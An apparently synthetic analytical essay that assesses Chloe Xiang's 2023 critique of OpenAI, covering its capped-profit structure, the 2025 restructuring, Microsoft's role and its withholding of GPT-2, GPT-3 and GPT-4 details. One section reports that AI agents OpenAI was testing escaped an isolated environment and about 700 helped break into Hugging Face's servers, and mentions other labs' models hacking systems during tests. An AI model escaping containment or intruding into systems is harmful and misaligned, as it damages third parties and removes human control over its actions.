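# Chloe Xiang's 2023 critique of OpenAI as corporate, closed-source and for-profit

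## What did Xiang's article argue, and what evidence did it use?

In *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be*, the journalist Chloe Xiang (2023) argued that OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had dropped its founding commitments. In the rest of the title, Xiang called the company corporate, closed-source and for-profit. The article ran on 28 February 2023 in Motherboard, the technology section of Vice. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and its stated goal is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, should benefit all of humanity.

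Xiang wrote often about AI for Motherboard in 2022 and 2023. The stories from spring 2023 on Vice's *Chloe Xiang* page cover the secrecy around OpenAI's model GPT-4, the hobbyists who got around its restrictions, and a mental health nonprofit that tested a chatbot on at-risk teenagers without their informed consent. Some of this work was original reporting. For Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), about a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of talking to a chatbot, Motherboard tested the app and got answers from the founders of the company behind it. The OpenAI article is instead an argument that Xiang built from documents and other people's reporting.

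A nonprofit has no owners to pay and must spend any surplus on its stated purpose. Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to produce more. It consists of code and model weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its maker. An API (application programming interface) is a paid connection through which customers use a model that stays on its maker's computers. Xiang wrote mostly of "source code", but outsiders who had a large model's code without its weights would still have to pay to train it.

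### The moment of publication

When Xiang's article appeared, ChatGPT had been out for three months. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and it had since introduced hundreds of millions of people to the company, according to VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post*. On 23 January, OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft. Microsoft would not disclose the amount, and the $10 billion figure reported in the press came from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, as GeekWire's *Microsoft's new multibillion-dollar OpenAI investment comes with new level of secrecy* noted.

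On 21 February, the consultancy Bain & Company (2023) announced an alliance to bring OpenAI's tools to its clients, starting with Coca-Cola. Xiang described this as bringing machine learning to Coca-Cola's operations, but the plans were mostly for marketing, and Coca-Cola's chief executive mentioned operations only as something to explore. On 24 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a long post on the company's plans for AGI. Xiang's article followed on 28 February.

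### The argument in order

Xiang began with these deals and Altman's post to show how far the company's tone and mission had moved. Xiang then cited OpenAI's promises in its 2015 founding statement to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to encourage researchers to share their papers and code. Xiang wrote that the OpenAI of 2023 was "neither transparent nor driven by positive human impact", and was instead driven by speed and profit, as critics including its co-founder Elon Musk had complained.

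According to Xiang, OpenAI changed course in 2018 and 2019. Xiang wrote that the early laboratory had no definite aim, quoting another co-founder, Greg Brockman, who admitted that its goal was "a little vague", and argued that this vagueness led OpenAI to look to capital for direction. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would need substantial resources, and in March 2019 it created a capped-profit company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards. The link between the vague goal and the search for capital is a weak inference by Xiang. OpenAI (2019) gave a more ordinary reason at the time, which was that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power and it would have to spend billions of dollars on it.

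Xiang also argued that OpenAI had kept the hype of its GPT-2 release but dropped the openness. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a language model, for fear of misuse, though some critics thought it was seeking publicity. It later released the model. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, sold access through an API and gave Microsoft a special licence. The article reports OpenAI's reasons for choosing an API, which were that the income would pay for research and that the company could step in when customers misused the model. Xiang added a third reason, which the article presents as a stated bias toward helping large companies.

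The last part concerns the products. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had lied to users and berated them. OpenAI could not reliably recognise text that its own chatbot had written, users were persuading ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions, and certain odd words and phrases made it malfunction. Xiang wrote that nobody could say exactly why, because OpenAI had not shared the code and probably did not fully understand the model itself. The second reason considerably weakens the first. If OpenAI cannot explain the failures with full access to the model, publishing the code would let more people look for the cause, but they might not find it.

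Xiang's conclusion is milder than the title. It asks readers to consider carefully whether OpenAI deserves the trust it wants from the public.

### Where the evidence came from

Nearly everything in the article was already public. Xiang quoted no interviews conducted by Motherboard, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

Xiang's main evidence is OpenAI's own publications: the founding announcement, the charter, the posts on the capped-profit company, GPT-2 and the API, and Altman's post. They are the best evidence in the article because any reader can look them up and compare the company's words with its later conduct. Xiang's quotations from the founding announcement match the text that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on AI risk. However, Xiang named Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman as founders, alongside Altman and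 Musk, while in the announcement Thiel and Hoffman appear only as donors, part of a group that had committed $1 billion. The founding members were engineers and scientists under Brockman and the research director, Ilya Sutskever, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. The error is small, and if anything it weakens the contrast Xiang wanted to draw, because it makes the early laboratory look more like an investors' project than it was.

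Xiang used earlier journalism for what official posts leave out. Brockman's remark came from The New Yorker, most likely from Tad Friend's profile of Altman, which Lashinsky (2016) praised that October in Fortune's *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*. Xiang's account of life inside the company relied on Karen Hao, who had spent three days at OpenAI's office for MIT Technology Review and found a "misalignment" between its public statements and its private practice. Xiang also cited Motherboard itself for the view that venture capitalists whose main goal is profit are unlikely to save humanity. Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit*, from March 2019, does end with a similar remark, but it was an opinion, and repeating it four years later adds no evidence.

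Xiang also quoted tweets by two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who had co-written a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. Xiang wrote that Google fired Gebru for publishing the paper. According to The Stanford Daily's *'Utopia for Whom?'*, Google fired her after she refused to withdraw it, before it had come out. Gebru mocked OpenAI for lacking "a single consistent definition" of AGI on its website. Bender accused the company's leaders of avoiding actual problems, because solving them would mean giving up power, and of wanting to "believe themselves gods".

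Neither tweet is about profit or source code. Other parts of Bender's thread were closer to Xiang's theme. Futurism's *Experts Slam OpenAI's Meaningless New Promises About AGI* quoted passages in which Bender listed harms that AI was already doing, including the theft of creative work and the spread of bias, and argued that an organisation that cared about benefiting humanity would not release technology that did such things. Xiang's article would have been stronger with this argument about OpenAI's purpose. Nobody in it defends Altman's post, although VentureBeat, in a piece that was also critical, found readers who called the post a must-read and thanked him for the reassurance.

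A synthesis like Xiang's can show that what a company said at one time conflicts with what it did at another. Collecting eight years of OpenAI's statements also helped readers who had first heard of the company through ChatGPT. The article has less evidence about why OpenAI's leaders changed course. For that, Xiang relied on Hao's reporting, which was by then three years old, the opinions of critics, and inference from the order of events. The article would also repeat any mistakes in the older accounts it drew on.

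### Altman's post

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, Altman wrote that AGI could bring abundance and speed up science, but also carried a serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. He planned to release successively more powerful systems so that people and institutions could adjust while the stakes were still fairly low, and he favoured independent audits before new releases. As safeguards, he cited the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests. That arrangement has since changed, and in October 2025 OpenAI added a note to the post saying its description of the company's structure was out of date.

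Xiang reported Altman as arguing that AI development should never be stopped. Altman wrote that it is not "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever", which rejects a permanent halt but not a temporary one. He also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, and thought that AGI projects might need to slow down together at critical moments. Xiang's paraphrase is therefore wrong, though understandable from a sceptical reader, since Altman named no threshold at which OpenAI itself would stop. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared Altman's post to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

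Xiang's reading of Altman's line that the "future of humanity should be determined by humanity" is also doubtful. Xiang wrote that he was referring to his own company, but nothing in the text supports this. In the same sentence, Altman wrote about the importance of sharing information about progress with the public, and in the next he asked for great scrutiny of all attempts to build AGI and for public consultation on major decisions. Perhaps Xiang was being ironic, and meant that a company that decides alone what to build and release is in practice deciding for everyone. That is a reasonable criticism of OpenAI's power, and Bender made it openly when she wrote that OpenAI's people think they are in a position to decide what benefits humanity.

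Gebru's complaint about definitions holds up better. In the post, OpenAI describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but its charter had defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A very clever system that acts only when someone asks it a question might meet the first definition but not the second, which requires autonomy. Xiang's own definition, human-level machine intelligence, is less demanding than either.

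Xiang did not mention the most relevant part of the post, a footnote in which Sam Altman explained that the founders had not expected scale, meaning ever larger models and more computing power, to matter as much as it did. Once they saw that it would, they concluded that they could not raise enough money as a nonprofit. Altman also wrote that OpenAI now believed it had been "wrong in our original thinking" about openness. It had moved from wanting to release everything to working out how to share access and benefits safely, though it still expected to publish some things. The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* noted this shift at the time and reported that OpenAI would keep publishing sparingly.

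Xiang was already discussing a document that gave OpenAI's side of the story. Quoting it would have helped the article's main claim, because the company admits to both changes there. It would also have made it harder to suggest that OpenAI was covering those changes with its old idealistic language.

### Three charges and one premise

"Corporate", "closed-source" and "for-profit" are separate complaints. "For-profit" concerns who may receive the company's earnings, and Xiang supported it with the 2019 restructuring and Microsoft's money. "Closed-source" concerns what outsiders may inspect and run, and the evidence for it was GPT-2 and GPT-3. "Corporate" is the loosest term and covers both the work for Bain and Coca-Cola and the competitive, secretive culture that Hao described. An organisation can fit any one of these descriptions without the others. A charity, for example, may keep its software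 secret.

When OpenAI's founders announced the organization, they said they did not aim to build value for shareholders, but they also said they expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies. A partnership with a consultancy therefore does not break any promise in that announcement.

Xiang connects the three points by assuming, without saying so, that a change in OpenAI's form shows a change in its purpose. Without that premise, the facts show only that OpenAI raises money in a new way and publishes less than it used to. OpenAI rejected the premise. When it announced the Microsoft deal in January 2023, it described its capped-profit structure, still under the nonprofit's control, as a way to raise capital "without sacrificing our core beliefs". Altman reasons the same way in his footnote, where he treats the change in form as necessary to serve the same purpose.

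Still, OpenAI's founders themselves wrote in 2015 that they could better focus on a positive human impact because their research was free from financial obligations. If they were right, obligations to investors should make that focus harder to keep, whatever OpenAI's leaders intend. This supports the claim that the new structure put OpenAI's mission at risk, which is weaker than the claim in Xiang's title. To show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, Xiang would need cases where the mission conflicted with making money and OpenAI chose the money.

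Alexander tried something like this. He reasoned that if OpenAI wanted society to adapt gradually, it would release one system, then wait for people to adjust and researchers to learn what they could from it before releasing the next. Instead, it released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander considered the possibility that OpenAI was "a normal corporation" issuing pleasant statements for normal corporate reasons, but he did not settle the question. Xiang's list of faults in Bing and ChatGPT could have served as similar evidence that commercial pressure had rushed the products out, but the article does not show that this happened.

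## Did OpenAI give up its nonprofit purpose for profit?

### What OpenAI promised about money

In 2015, OpenAI's founders promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That promise did not rule out earning money or raising it from investors, but investors expect a return, even when an agreement limits it, and OpenAI took on investors in 2019. Their investment is the best support in Xiang's article for calling OpenAI "for-profit".

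OpenAI kept using the phrase in the annual tax filings where American charities describe their mission. The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's filings and found it still there in 2021. The phrase was arguably still true of the nonprofit, which had no shareholders, but most of OpenAI's staff had by then moved to a company with investors to repay.

Xiang also cited the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources, but left out the second half of the sentence. In it, OpenAI promised to always "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among its staff and backers that might stop AGI from benefiting everyone. The omission was unfair to OpenAI, and Xiang also missed a useful test of whether OpenAI had let such conflicts grow, which would break the Charter in a way that raising money does not.

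Later evidence on this point is bad for OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical web page from autumn 2026, documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed that OpenAI had a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Altman had personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The critics call this self-dealing. A stake does not prove that anyone steered a contract, but it seems unlikely that a company diligently minimising conflicts would have so many.

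### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The nonprofit was in charge as the general partner, and its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the returns without running the business. They all signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake.

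OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision on payouts. As OpenAI described them, these rules covered stakes in the partnership itself, not a director's shares in a supplier such as Cerebras.

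OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake returned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If it returned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

A cap that high matters only if the company succeeds on a scale that very few companies reach, and Vice called the caps "extremely modest" at the time. OpenAI had already said that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. In that case, most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

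OpenAI expected to agree on lower multiples in later rounds, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans to change its structure, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details by November 2025.

Xiang wrongly stated that OpenAI had "shed its non-profit status". The nonprofit still existed in 2023 and controlled the business. Motherboard itself had reported in 2019 that the nonprofit would own the new partnership. Nine months after Xiang's article, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, which only a board with real control could do, though he was back within days. Xiang could accurately have written that OpenAI had moved most of its work into a business that could pay investors.

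### Products and Microsoft

Xiang could have found better evidence in OpenAI's 2019 announcement. In it, OpenAI wrote that it could build the most value by working only on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Fifteen months later, in June 2020, it launched its paid API.

This did not strictly break a promise, because OpenAI had only described what it hoped and believed "today". But OpenAI had planned to build AGI first and look for revenue afterwards, which would have kept paying customers from influencing the research. It gave up that order very quickly. In a later account of its history, OpenAI wrote that it "became a product company" once its research was relevant to the real world, and that it learned from how people used its systems.

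Microsoft's role grew over the same years. It invested $1 billion in July 2019, obtained an exclusive GPT-3 licence in September 2020 that gave it alone access to the model itself, and invested billions more in January 2023. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit did.

Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's technology. Before the restructuring, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so OpenAI could keep AGI off the market if that seemed best for humanity. Not For Private Gain noted that this exclusion is gone. But Microsoft's shares do not let it appoint OpenAI's directors, so it would be an overstatement to say that Microsoft controls the company.

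### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI's defence, given in Altman's footnote, is that a nonprofit could not have raised enough money for this research. The company's later fundraising supports this. OpenAI is now seeking up to $20 billion in a single funding round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Critics such as Lévesque (2026) accept the point too, writing in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, that the rising cost of training and running AI systems forces companies to raise money.

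This justifies having investors, but it is a weaker argument for the changes OpenAI proposed in 2024, because the company had already raised billions from Microsoft with the caps and the nonprofit's control in place. OpenAI answered that investors putting in much larger sums wanted conventional shares. That is probably true, but it also means that investors' wishes helped decide how much power the nonprofit would keep. The founders had set up a nonprofit to avoid this kind of pressure.

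Lévesque compared Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that also has a trust to protect its mission. Lévesque concluded that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. If Lévesque is right, Xiang put too much weight on legal form, because OpenAI would have faced much the same pressure under a purer nonprofit structure and might still have given in to it.

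### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In May 2025 it backed down and said the nonprofit would stay in control, though it would remove the profit caps. In a letter that month, OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and argued that many of the claims in a petition against it would fail if the facts were presented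 fairly.

The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025. The table draws on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can stop a model's release on safety grounds |
| Where the mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
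| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all returns above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through the powers above |

OpenAI made 20 concessions in return for the California and Delaware attorneys general agreeing not to object to its recapitalization. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the concessions to California. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed in his department's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that they ensured the proper use of charitable assets and put safety first. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*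 (2025).

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the company's directors. A legal summary, JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, describes the foundation's power to remove them as exclusive too. But Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

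The directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the risk falls within OpenAI's own thresholds. The ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation apply to everything else, including lobbying. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, pointed out that the board of such a company must consider society's interests but decides for itself how much weight to give them.

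The obvious weakness is the overlap between the two boards. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule decisions they had made as company directors. Critics quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the deal had many gaps. Not For Private Gain called it a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

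It is harder to judge whether the nonprofit got a good price. Without a cap, an investor whose $10 million turns into $1.5 billion keeps all of it, including the $500 million that would have gone to the nonprofit. In exchange, the nonprofit's share rose from about 2 percent to 26 percent. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

So the nonprofit is better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, and probably worse off if AGI makes OpenAI as valuable as its leaders used to expect. Outsiders can't calculate how valuable OpenAI would have to become before the nonprofit is worse off, because OpenAI has published neither the old caps nor the size of the warrant. The coalition also worried that the warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed when its committee may need to slow the company down.

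### The missing word "safely"

In its 2024 tax filing, released in November 2025, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the mission no longer included the word "safely", and that Ebrahim, who first noticed the change, was alarmed.

The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because the new wording nearly matches the 2018 Charter. OpenAI may simply have updated the filing to match a sentence it had used for years. The OpenAI Foundation uses the same sentence on its website. The Charter also has a section on long-term safety, and the attorneys general made the new company adopt the Charter as its principles.

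The same revision removed the clause about financial return, and the Charter has no equivalent. This removal received less attention, though it is more relevant to Xiang's charge. Dropping the clause was at least honest, because by then it was not true of the business.

### The first year under the new terms

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the concessions one by one. It judged OpenAI compliant on several, including the Foundation's power over appointments and the publication of the Charter. It could only presume compliance on much of the rest, because the relevant contracts and meetings are not public.

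The best evidence in OpenAI's favor came from Zico Kolter, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance from the company. Neither the models nor the length of the delays is public, but his testimony shows that the nonprofit has delayed the company's products for safety reasons.

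The evidence against OpenAI is mainly about an attack in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, and about 700 of them helped break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI did not discover until a week after the attack that its own models were behind it.

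Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI might be breaking the rule that only the mission should count in safety decisions. It also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit's grantmaking has also started slowly. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than one percent of its stake, which was then worth close to $200 billion. American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5 percent.

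California sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026) that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

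The attack comes closer than anything in Xiang's article to a case of OpenAI putting its business ahead of its mission. But California has not yet proved its allegation about the motive. Carelessness would explain the decisions of June and July about as well as greed, and models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI has also slowed down somewhat to its own disadvantage, pausing some training and testing when its next model, Astra, approached a critical level of hacking ability.

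OpenAI has met one deadline since the coalition began its review. On 9 September, about six weeks before the attorneys general's time limit, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director, out of eleven, to sit only on the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

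The company's first annual report on its mission should help them do so. It was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December.

OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In September it ruled out going public in 2026, a decision that The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) attributed to safety. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). EconoTimes reported that by 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, and that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it wanted from private investors to $1.25 trillion because too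 few were interested at the earlier price. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that, after the listing, the Foundation will still appoint the directors and its safety committee will still be able to stop a release.

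## Did OpenAI break a promise of open research?

### What OpenAI said in public

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that any patents "will be shared with the world". Only the line about patents is a promise. The line about publishing left OpenAI free to withhold some work, so Xiang overstated it when she described it as a commitment to "freely sharing code".

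OpenAI has since changed the text. In the copy that Conn posted on launch day, the founders wanted AI to be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's site now ends "as possible". The edit is odd because the word "safely" supports OpenAI's later defence that it never meant to share dangerous work.

OpenAI was more definite in its filings with the government. In its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which still leaves it a lot of discretion. But in its 2016 application for tax exemption, it wrote that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission" and that it would share its software under open-source licences, according to *Documents Show OpenAI's Long Journey from Nonprofit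 to USD 157B Valued Company*, an Associated Press story published by LatestLY. The tax authorities approved the application two months later.

This comes closer to a promise, because OpenAI was asking for something in return, but it was probably not binding. In *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024), Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who specialises in nonprofits, says that a charity may change its plans as long as it reports the change in its annual tax returns, as OpenAI had done.

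OpenAI made its plainest promise on an early "About" page, from when it had 60 full-time staff, where it wrote that it "will not keep information private for private benefit". It added that in the long term it expected to keep some technologies private because of safety concerns. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI again expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

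Neither text mentions competitors as a reason for secrecy, so whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on why it stopped publishing as well as how much it withheld.

### What the founders said in private

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders never planned to release everything. In June 2015 Altman told Musk they would have "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

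On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe, and sent him a blog post arguing this. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that the post was about a scenario in which AI improves very suddenly and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, he wrote, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

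OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange after Musk sued, to show he had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The exchange is good evidence against Musk but a weaker answer to everyone else, since the public did not see the email for eight years. In the main text of its post, OpenAI cut the quotation off just before Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". The full email came out at the same time, and VentureBeat quoted the remark.

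Musk was thinking about recruitment too. Three days before the launch, he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". But a recruiting message can still be a commitment to the people it recruits. Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus some stock. People who accepted so much less may well have cared about being able to publish.

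The founders did not completely hide their reservations about openness. In March 2016 a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI sincerely intended to be open, which also helped with hiring, but it made an exception for safety from the start. It made a firmer promise not to keep secrets for private benefit.

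### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Xiang's first case is GPT-2, which the article says OpenAI released three months after withholding it. The full release took nine months, and the largest version available after three was less than a quarter of the full size. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. In November it released the largest version, with 1.5 billion, along with its code.

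Xiang also quoted OpenAI as calling the release "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI", but OpenAI wrote that phrase in its August post, while it was still withholding the full model and defending that decision. The phrase referred to staged release combined with sharing models privately with partners.

OpenAI used the delay to have four research organisations study the model. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the largest version 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version before it. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of real misuse. By August it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay could not keep the technology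 away from capable people for long.

GPT-2 is a poor example of a broken promise, because OpenAI gave a safety reason for delaying its release, looked for evidence and published the model in the end.

GPT-3 is a better example, but Xiang misread the main source. In its announcement of the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models:

- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
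- The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could easily benefit from them, and OpenAI hoped an API would make them accessible to smaller businesses and organisations.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse through an API, whereas it could not adjust access to a model it had already released.

Xiang based the phrase "stated bias toward helping large companies" on the second reason. OpenAI had said the opposite, and its sentence about smaller businesses directly follows the one Xiang quoted. This is probably the article's worst error, because it leaves readers thinking OpenAI admitted to favouring big business.

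A fair objection would have been that the cost of running GPT-3 explains why OpenAI offered an API, but not why it did not publish the weights. It could have done both, and other companies could then have run the model for small customers.

The misuse argument is stronger. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live and could cut off customers who used the model for spam or harassment. But the same control let OpenAI decide who could study the model. Its academic access programme started with very few researchers, although tens of thousands had applied.

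The first reason OpenAI gave was money, which is the hardest to reconcile with its promise about private benefit, especially after it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI could reply that the income paid for its mission. It had also published a paper and a model card (a short description of the model and its limits), so it was withholding the product more than the science.

Xiang's claim that shared code was "nowhere to be seen" by 2023 is also wrong. Five months before the article, OpenAI released the code and weights of Whisper, a speech recognition model.

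### GPT-4

Two weeks after the article appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4 in a way that supported Xiang's charge better than anything in the article. Xiang covered the release in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*. OpenAI had published a 98-page technical report that left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how the company had put together the training data and trained the model. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons.

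This time Xiang interviewed researchers. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said it was hard for scientists to rely on results they could not verify or replicate, and objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the environmental impact or the hours human evaluators had worked. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said calling the document a technical report was misleading, since it had no technical details. He expected other companies to follow OpenAI's example, and found it ironic that a company founded on openness had started the practice.

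Sutskever defended the decision in remarks to The Verge that Xiang quoted, saying that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He also said "we were wrong" about OpenAI's earlier openness, and predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

He was more specific with Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. He said OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do serious harm.

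So OpenAI's chief scientist ranked competition above safety, and what OpenAI withheld fits that ranking. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. Their 2024 assessment of GPT-4, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), gave no points for the size and sources of the training data, the energy used, or data workers' wages. Knowing the wages would not help someone misuse the model. Knowing the energy use would hardly help either, though a rival could use it to estimate how much computing power OpenAI had needed.

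The data scientist Ben Schmidt suspected a third motive. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), he argued that hiding the training data makes it harder for people to sue over the use of their work. Artists had sued Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on a public dataset that anyone could search for their own pictures. Schmidt had no direct evidence of OpenAI's motive, but the risk of lawsuits was real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic later settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. Legal risk would explain why OpenAI kept the data secret, but not why it also withheld the model's size.

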